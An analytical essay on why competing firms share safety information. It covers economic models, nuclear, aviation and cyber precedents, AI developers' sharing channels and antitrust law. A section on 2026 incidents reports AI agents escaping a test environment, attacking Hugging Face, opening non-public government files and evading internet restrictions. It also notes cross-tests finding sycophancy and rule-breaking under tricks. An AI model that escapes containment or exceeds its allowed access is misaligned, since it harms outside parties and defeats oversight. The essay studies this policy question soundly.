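Kestrel can gain from sharing its findings if doing so leads both firms to raise their prices. Suppose each firm's sales are 100 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price, and production costs nothing. Each charges 83.3 and earns 6,944. Kestrel then shares its findings, which raises demand for Marlow's product by 10 units at any given prices and lowers demand for Kestrel's by 2. Marlow raises its price, which lets Kestrel raise its own to 84.5, and Kestrel's profit rises to 7,144. If the products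 had been less alike, with 0.2 in place of 0.8, sharing would have reduced Kestrel's profit from 3,086 to 3,031.

This is why Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more in more competitive industries. Larger firms also share more. Sharing and security spending reinforce each other, because a firm's findings are more valuable to its rival if the firm has spent more. When one firm does more of either, the other's best response is to do more of both.

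The result holds only if sharing makes customers more willing to buy the rival's product. If sharing makes them less willing, the firms share nothing. The model also assumes that the firms expect to keep selling alongside each other. A laboratory that expects the winner to take the whole market has little to gain from its rival's higher prices, so the pessimistic model is probably a better guide to a close race.

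### Four developers and one flaw

The gain from sharing can still be large. Suppose four developers are building similar products that contain the same flaw, and each has a 30% chance of finding it. If their tests are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 76%.

Suppose four developers test separately for the same flaw, and each has a 30% chance of finding it. At least one finds it 76% of the time, but all four find it less than 1% of the time. If they don't share their results, at least one developer almost always releases a flawed product, and about 75% of the time some developers know about the flaw while others do not. If they pool their results, the chance that someone finds the flaw is still 76%, but all four then learn of it.

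Even if free-riding cut each developer's chance of finding the flaw from 30% to 9%, pooled testing would still be slightly more likely to find it than a single developer testing alone at full effort.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose no developer's tests can detect certain flaws. In the table below, each developer still finds 30% of all flaws, but only from among the detectable ones.

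| Flaws that nobody's tests can detect | Each developer's chance with a detectable flaw | Chance that pooled testing finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 76% |
| 25% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% |

In the last row, the four developers all find the same flaws, so they gain nothing by pooling their results. Adding more developers doesn't help with flaws that none of their tests can detect. Ten developers with independent tests would together find a flaw 97% of the time, but if half the flaws were undetectable, no number of developers could find more than half of them.

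Some evidence suggests that AI systems share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Some models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could have affected these figures.

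These studies measured mistakes by models, not by the people who test them. The two kinds of mistake are connected if developers use models to check other models, but the correlations can't be put directly into the table above. A warning is also more useful when models are similar, since a flaw in one is more likely to exist in the others. It is probably best for developers to test in different ways and then share the results, because they may all miss the same things if they agree on a single method beforehand.

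### Safety knowledge that makes rivals bolder

The most serious argument against sharing is that rivals may use safety knowledge to take bigger risks. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues explored this in their safety–performance model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every company. Each company can then release the same system at a lower risk, or a more powerful one at the old risk. Competition pushes companies towards the more powerful system, which may erase the whole safety gain. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, cheaper safety methods help because greater capability adds no danger of its own.

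This is the risk compensation described earlier, and it can happen even without rivals. *Notes on risk compensation* analyses a single developer that chooses how far to push its technology. In a simple numerical version, a disaster is worth 0 to the developer, having no technology is worth 10, and having the technology safely is worth 10 + *C*, where *C* is the technology's capability. The chance of disaster is *C*/*S*, where *S* is the amount of safety knowledge. The developer does best by choosing *C* = (*S* − 10)/2, or no technology if *S* is 10 or less.

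| Safety knowledge *S* | Capability chosen | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if capability can't exceed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 40 | 15 | 38% | 13% |
| 100 | 45 | 45% | 5% |

As safety knowledge improves, the danger keeps rising if capability has no limit, but rises at first and then falls if it does. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that aircraft followed the second pattern. If they had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anybody would have flown and fewer planes would have crashed. But once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight.

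In a post, Modeling Cooperation makes a similar point about companies that have already pushed performance as far as they practically can. These companies can't turn a safety improvement into more performance, so the improvement lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that safety improvements would increase overall risk in practice, because in the Trager model this happens only under restrictive assumptions.

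*Safety Not Guaranteed* treats an increase as a more realistic possibility. In one of its examples, cutting the disaster risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would lead two states with fairly low enmity to use a technology they would otherwise both have left alone for now. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it makes a powerful technology much safer.

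That advice applies to safeguards but not to warnings, which tend to have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer in the table believes that *S* is 20 and chooses a capability of 5. If *S* is really 12.5, the true chance of disaster is 40%. If the developer learns the true value from a warning, it cuts its capability to 1.25, and the chance of disaster falls to 10%. Kestrel's fire report is mostly a warning, while a cheaper fire test is a safeguard.

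Sharing a safeguard does more harm than good when rivals respond by adding more danger than it removes. This is most likely when fear has been holding them back, when they could still gain a lot of performance, and when the safeguard makes the technology only slightly safer. In the example of the four developers, pooling independent tests cuts each one's chance of missing the flaw from 70% to 24%. They would cancel that gain if they built products about 2.9 times as likely to contain such a flaw. If half of all flaws are undetectable, the chance of missing one falls only to 51%, and products 1.4 times as likely to contain a flaw would cancel the gain. Developers who believed their tests were independent might still make flaws 2.9 times as likely, and a flaw would then be more than twice as likely to reach their customers as if they had never pooled their results.

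## Industries in which competitors pool safety information

Competitors in some industries warn one another of dangers, even though the risk of lawsuits, lost sales and free-riding discourages it. In the United States, nuclear utilities and airlines pool safety information through systems set up after disasters that an earlier warning might have prevented. Companies have also had centres for sharing information about cyberattacks since the 1990s, and a federal exchange since 2016, but these have produced weaker results.

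### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut off its emergency supply. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and came to no harm. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it sent no warning. Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a Babcock & Wilcox plant run by a different utility, and the operators made the same mistake. That reactor was close to full power, and about half of its core melted, which destroyed the reactor.

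The American nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that runs a power reactor in the country belongs to it. Members report equipment failures and operating mistakes to INPO, whose staff warn every plant about the serious ones and recommend changes. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant and checks, among other things, whether the plant has acted on the warnings. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

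INPO keeps its reports and grades from the public so that plant staff will speak frankly. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. But the utilities' chief executives meet privately each year and learn how one another's plants are doing, which is uncomfortable for the executive whose plant is doing worst. A low grade also costs a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes grades into account when it sets premiums. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO.

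In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how the US nuclear power industry changed after the Three Mile Island accident, and presents the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a powerful force behind the change. His title reflects a belief within the industry that a serious accident at any plant would turn the public against every plant. This weakest-link problem gives a careful utility a selfish reason to inspect a careless one.

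Peer pressure alone did not always work. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant in private for years, but its owner had not fixed the problems. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO seems to have had more influence once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

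A common measure of how well reactors run is how often their safety systems shut them down unexpectedly. In 1980 American reactors averaged about seven of these shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. The figure was below two by the early 1990s, and since about 2000 the typical reactor has gone most years without one. Fewer shutdowns mean that the safety equipment has to work less often. But the owner also loses days of output with each shutdown, so utilities had a reason to prevent them even without INPO.

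Shutdown counts can also miss serious faults. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The NRC had warned every plant about this kind of corrosion in 1988. In 2001, after another plant found cracks in a similar part, the NRC asked vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner was slow to act on these warnings and negotiated a delay of about six weeks for the inspection.

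### Pilots, controllers and airlines

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

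The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anybody. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read each report, sometimes phone the reporter, and then return the slip with the reporter's name. They send urgent warnings to the people who can fix the hazard and put anonymous accounts in a public database.

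The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish the people who write them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It may still discover a violation in some other way, for instance from radar. If so, it can put the violation on the pilot's record, but it waives the fine or suspension provided that:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified;
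- the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the past five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

Pilots therefore have a reason to report their mistakes. For example, a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude might face a 5% chance of a 60-day suspension, which is an expected loss of three days' flying. Filing a report takes half an hour and removes that expected loss. The FAA gives up little, because it would never have heard about most of these mistakes without the reports.

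NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports about a hazard may mean only that more people have heard of it. The database can reveal that a problem exists, but it is a poor measure of how common the problem is. Protection from discipline matters a great deal to the people who report. In 2008 a similar scheme at American Airlines lapsed because the pilots' union and the company could not agree on how much protection to give.

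The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which dates from the late 1990s, brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA. They study accidents, estimate how many of them each fix would have prevented, and agree on which fixes to adopt. Since 2007 they have also been able to use a pool of airlines' flight data and internal safety reports. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the pool and hides which airline each record came from. Airlines join voluntarily, though the FAA can turn a recommendation into a rule. The team claims that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

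Pooled safety records are of little use if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then went through existing records from the airport and found 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

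### Sharing signs of a cyberattack

Companies have a common enemy in hackers, which ought to make it easier for them to cooperate. American banks set up an information-sharing centre in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged industries to do so, and the electricity, health and other sectors have similar centres. Companies choose whether to join. A member that detects an attack sends the details to its centre, which can remove the company's name before alerting the others. A colour code shows how widely recipients may share the information.

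Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies that share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other are protected from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The antitrust agencies had already said in 2014 that such claims were unlikely. Sharing is voluntary, and companies must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

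It also led to Automated Indicator Sharing, a free federal exchange that passes signs of an attack, such as a hostile internet address, from computer to computer in real time. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, by Congress's auditors, credits the Act with giving organisations outside the federal government sharing tools that they had lacked. But many of them stopped using the exchange. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an inspection by the Department of Homeland Security's watchdog, gives these figures:

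| Year | Participants | Threat indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The changes in the last column mostly reflect what two participants did. Nearly all of the fall in 2022 happened because one federal body, which had shared about 9 million indicators, left. In 2024 a single private company supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal collection. Without it, the total would have been below 2.3 million. The company is a security platform that passes on data from its own customers, so the information came from more sources than these percentages suggest. But if the company left, the exchange would again lose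 most of its contents. Running the exchange costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

The quality of the information was also poor. In DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), participants complained that most threat indicators came with too little context to act on. One reason is that analysts sometimes extract an indicator from a secret source, and the context has to stay secret.

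The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, combines the findings of seven departments' inspectors and concluded that sharing had improved overall. But the Commerce Department still could not tell whether many cyber threat indicators were out of date, and one Treasury office received some indicators weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Energy Department officials said their industry partners were tired of the number of indicators. The Justice Department reported that some companies still feared antitrust liability, although the Act protects them from it.

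These inspections may understate how useful the exchange is. Sharing centres and commercial products pass its data on to organisations that the table does not count. The participants DHS OIG interviewed for its 2025 inspection found the exchange useful, but only 10 of the 135 it approached replied, and satisfied participants may have been more likely to reply. The inspectors also counted indicators rather than the attacks they stopped, and those counts are weak evidence of how much harm the exchange prevented.

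Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, when the Act's legal protections were fully in force, so those protections evidently weren't enough to keep organisations in the exchange. The Act makes sharing less risky, but a company that shares is still no better off than one that only receives information. By contrast, a pilot who reports to NASA may escape a penalty by doing so. DHS OIG also blames the agency that runs the exchange for doing too little to recruit participants.

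The protections have become temporary. They expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored them on 12 November until the end of January 2026. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the next renewal, which President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 and which also covered the period after the original expiry. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in early November, in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, that a further stopgap keeps them in place until 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate has not begun to debate its own version. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* lists 35 business associations that support the extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee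 responsible for the Act, opposes a long renewal unless it bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

The lapse in 2025 was a weak test of how much the protections matter, because it was short and companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew a law with support in both parties. Companies kept sharing during those weeks, according to Data Protection Report (2025), although they had to reconsider the legal risks. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

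### How much of the improvement came from sharing

Nuclear power and aviation both became much safer after competitors began to pool information, but much else changed at the same time. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded better training, clearer control rooms and new emergency procedures, and it stationed more inspectors at the plants. Many American reactors were also new in 1980, and new reactors tend to shut down more often while their operators are learning. No group of American reactors stayed outside INPO, so its members can't be compared with non-members.

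In aviation, the FAA attributes the 83% fall to new aircraft and regulations as well as to the safety team. Airline deaths depend on a handful of crashes, so a single disaster can change the figures for a decade. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, found that the risk of death per passenger boarding has roughly halved every ten years worldwide since the late 1960s. If the American risk would have halved anyway, 50 of the 83 percentage points would have come without the team. This estimate is rough because the worldwide trend includes the United States and countries that copied its methods.

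MITRE's pool opened in 2007, so it can't explain much of an improvement that ended in 2008. For most of that decade, the team relied heavily on accident investigation reports, which anybody could read. The team's early record is therefore better evidence that it helps competitors to agree on what to fix than that it helps them to share private files.

The effects of sharing and regulation may be impossible to separate, because shared findings often lead to new rules. The safety team promoted instruments that warn pilots when they are flying towards high ground. The FAA made these instruments compulsory on airliners by 2005, so even airlines that hadn't read any of the research had to install them.

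The clearest evidence that sharing helps comes from Davis-Besse in 1977 and the United crew in 1974. In each case somebody had identified the exact hazard, but another company's staff did not know about it and would probably have acted differently if they had. But people remember these two cases because disasters followed. Nobody has a similar list of warnings that proved useless, or that people read and ignored.

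On balance, sharing probably helped in both industries, and seems to have helped most when someone checked whether the recipients had acted. INPO's inspectors do this at every plant and the FAA can do it by making a rule, but the federal cyber exchange has no equivalent.

### What would be different in a race

When the utilities founded INPO, most had regional monopolies and charged prices regulated by the state, so a utility that admitted to a fault lost no customers to its neighbours. This changed from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors before and after these sales and found that safety did not get worse, and that it improved on some measures.

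Sharing can therefore survive ordinary competition. But these companies were selling electricity from existing reactors, and a rival's good year did not shut them out of the market. None of them stood to lose a reward for being first, so Hausman's result gives little reason to expect sharing to survive in a race.

Utilities also pay for one another's accidents. If damage to the public exceeds a plant's own insurance, federal law requires the owners of every reactor in the country to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Airlines' finances are less closely tied to one another's accidents. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (1998), by Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal, found that after a crash, share prices did better at airlines that shared many routes with the one that had crashed than at those that shared few. This suggests that some passengers switched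 to a rival while others flew less. An airline's closest competitors may therefore have the least to lose from its accidents. In a race for a single prize, one competitor's accident could put the others ahead, unless it led the government to stop them all.

A mature technology also provides more warnings. American airlines make roughly 25,000 flights a day, so a fault that appears once in 10,000 flights will turn up two or three times a day, usually without killing anyone. Several airlines fly the same model of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one applies directly to the others. A laboratory with a handful of prototypes would wait a long time to see the same fault, and might have changed the design by then.

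Finally, the companies that pool reports in these industries mostly operate technology that they buy from other companies. An airline that describes a problem with its Boeing aircraft reveals none of its own designs. Manufacturers are closer to being in a race. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model that was selling quickly, and it left a new flight-control system out of the pilots' manuals. In 2017 it discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after a MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, so the airlines could not have warned one another about the alert before that crash. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia five months later, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from one of those sensors had triggered the new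 system.

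## What AI developers share, and what competition law allows

An AI developer, like Boeing but unlike an airline, builds the technology it sells and has designs to protect. The leading developers have still exchanged some safety information since 2025, and in September 2026 several of their chief executives called for the industry to slow down. American competition law generally lets rivals warn each other about dangers, but an agreement to slow down can closely resemble a cartel.

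### Channels between developers

The main arrangements differ in what they cover, who takes part and whether anybody can enforce them.

| Channel | Content | Parties | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | All members signed, but sharing is voluntary |
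| Cross-evaluation (summer 2025) | Safety tests of each other's models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Voluntary and one-off |
| Cross-testing contract (in negotiation, September 2026) | Safety tests of each other's commercial models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Legally binding, if signed |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, outside audits, board review | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Voluntary |
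| Paris call (November 2026) | Early warnings and some independent testing | Ten companies, six governments | A pledge, with no clear means of enforcement |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Undecided |

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its 2025 information-sharing agreement covers flaws that could make a model unsafe, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Most of this is safety information, but a warning about a dangerous capability also reveals something about how advanced a member's models are. The Forum has no equivalent of INPO's inspectors. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't tell how many warnings members send or whether anybody acts on them.

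One use of the channel did become public in April 2026, when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which cheaply reproduces much of its ability. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Distilled models may lack the original's safeguards, so the sharing has a safety purpose, but it also protects the members' profits.

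Reporting people who copy AI models is about the easiest kind of cooperation for rivals. When Google reports a copier, OpenAI and Anthropic gain and Google loses nothing to them. This sharing is therefore weak evidence that the companies would report their own embarrassing failures. People familiar with the effort told reporters that the companies limited even this sharing because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. These people may have had an interest in saying so, since the companies wanted clearer rules.

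### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards switched off. They published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

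OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier than o3 to trick into breaking their safety rules. On questions designed to get models to make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

The comparisons were rough because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them, but a second tester is useful for the same reason.

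The companies managed this during a dispute. That August, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic may adopt a more formal version of cross-testing. They were negotiating a legally binding contract but had not concluded it by 22 September, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Each would test the other's commercial models through the same connection that paying customers use. Neither would keep the data, which should calm fears of distillation. The contract would also reveal little about either company's progress, because it would cover only models already on sale.

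### A standards body and an accord

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

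The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but dropped the idea when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

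Without federal oversight, the AI body would lack much of what makes FINRA work. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. But a developer could refuse to join the AI body, or leave when a standard became expensive. Federal supervision has also helped financial self-regulators defend some of their rules against antitrust claims, and the AI body could not use that defence.

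The government has its own arrangement with the industry. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed what the White House called a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This White House Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. On 3 December the companies met officials and set some dates, which Reuters reported:

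- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems unexpectedly.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The value of an audit depends on who does it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the Accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, even though her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

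None of these steps requires a company to tell its rivals anything. An auditor who worked for two developers might notice the same fault at both, but would normally owe each client confidentiality. The Paris call comes closer to a duty to warn. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, promise early warnings so that they can respond to threats together. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

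### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Several incidents in 2026 tested how quickly developers disclose bad news. In the most serious, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table gives dates for four incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. "By" marks the latest possible date.

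| Incident | Occurred | Developer knew | Those affected knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files linked to an Australian health data site | June | By late September | By late September | Late September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July |
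| An OpenAI agent in training evades internet restrictions and contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September |

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a detailed technical report in late August, alongside reviews by outside organisations.

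The law firm Holland & Knight calls the Hugging Face attack the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. But Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's incidents began in April. They became public only after the attack, so the order in which incidents become public does not reliably show the order in which they happened. It is debatable whether Anthropic's incidents count as a loss of control, since the company attributed them to misconfigured tests.

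An earlier warning from Anthropic could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if somebody at Anthropic knew about the break-ins before 11 July, and the public dates do not settle whether anyone did. If so, the Forum's agreement already provided a confidential way to tell OpenAI. At Three Mile Island, the operators repeated a mistake from another plant. The AI incidents were less alike, because Anthropic's models reached real systems through faulty test settings, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. A warning might still have led OpenAI to check whether that environment was as closed as it believed.

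OpenAI could have learned from the June incident without information from a rival. If it had noticed at the time that one of its agents was opening files on a real government site, it would have had some warning before July. Slow detection may therefore have mattered as much as secrecy between companies.

The September incident is stronger evidence that information alone is not enough. By then OpenAI had studied the July attack in detail and paused some of its training, but another agent still got past its restrictions. The consequences were much smaller than in July, and OpenAI stopped the training run.

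Faster disclosure would probably have helped the outsiders most. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Australian incident involved an older data site and affected other federal and state systems. The Australian government has since ordered a check of all its systems for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. The check could have begun about three months earlier if the government had known about the incident in June.

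The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and in November it announced plans for a law that would require developers to report incidents quickly. A government review also recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement mentioned no limit on how officials could use the reports. Pilots were reluctant to report to the FAA because they worried about how it would use their reports, until NASA took over collecting them.

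California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But the law generally counts a developer's loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Developers would probably not have to report break-ins that hurt nobody.

The planned contract between OpenAI and Anthropic also would not have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model, and the contract applies only to commercial models.

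### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so American courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, so nobody has to prove actual harm. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Individuals who violate the act can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

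Kestrel and Marlow, the two battery laboratories, could cooperate in several ways:

- **Kestrel warns Marlow about fires in cold cells.** Each still decides for itself what to sell and when, so there is little legal risk.
- **They pay for a joint fire-testing laboratory.** A court would apply the rule of reason and would probably approve.
- **They agree to sell only cells that pass a fire test.** This is a product standard. It is easier to defend if the test is objective and open to smaller rivals.
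- **They agree not to launch before next spring.** This looks like a restriction of output, and a court might condemn it without considering the danger of fires.

Holland & Knight similarly argues that AI developers that jointly fund safety research but each set their own timetables are much safer in court than those that promise to slow down together.

An agreement between competitors may be illegal even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for public safety. It held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition.

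The rule of reason is an awkward test for a pacing agreement. A court can count a safer product as a benefit to buyers. It is less clear whether the court can also count the benefit to everyone else of avoiding a catastrophe, which might be the main reason for the agreement.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts judge a research venture under the rule of reason, which weighs its effects on competition, and partners who notify the government in advance can be liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. But the protection generally does not cover terms that restrict the partners' other research, and a pacing agreement would consist mostly of such terms.

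### Why threat data differs from pace

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce the antitrust laws, said in a joint statement that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical data, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, but not prices, costs, output, customers or business plans.

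A legal analysis on Mondaq applies this distinction to AI. Reports of incidents, weaknesses, misuse and defences resemble cyber threat data. Discussions of release dates, spending on training, model capabilities and the speed of development come much closer to breaking competition law, because companies compete on all of these.

In the terms used for technology races, antitrust law is most permissive about sharing safety information and most restrictive about sharing capability information. If Anthropic tells Google about a way of tricking models into breaking their rules, Google can fix its own model and still release it whenever it likes. If the two companies agree on a release date, customers lose the benefit of competition over timing, whether or not the models are any safer.

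Companies in a pacing agreement need information about each other's capabilities to check that none of them is racing in secret, but this is the information that rivals are least free to exchange.

An independent evaluator could partly solve this problem by inspecting each company and reporting only whether it had kept its promises. But passing sensitive data through a middleman does not make an exchange lawful. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which Atlantic City casinos allegedly gave current, non-public data to a shared pricing service. A federal appeals court allowed the claim to proceed in July 2026, partly because each casino allegedly knew that the others were also supplying data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas. An evaluator that told one developer about another's release plans would raise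 a similar legal question.

General guidance on joint projects is also missing, because in December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Those guidelines said the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration if the participants had no more than 20% of the market. They said the same of joint research if there were at least three other independent efforts. Neither rule covered agreements that were illegal *per se*, so neither would have protected a bare promise to slow down. In July 2026 the agencies were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

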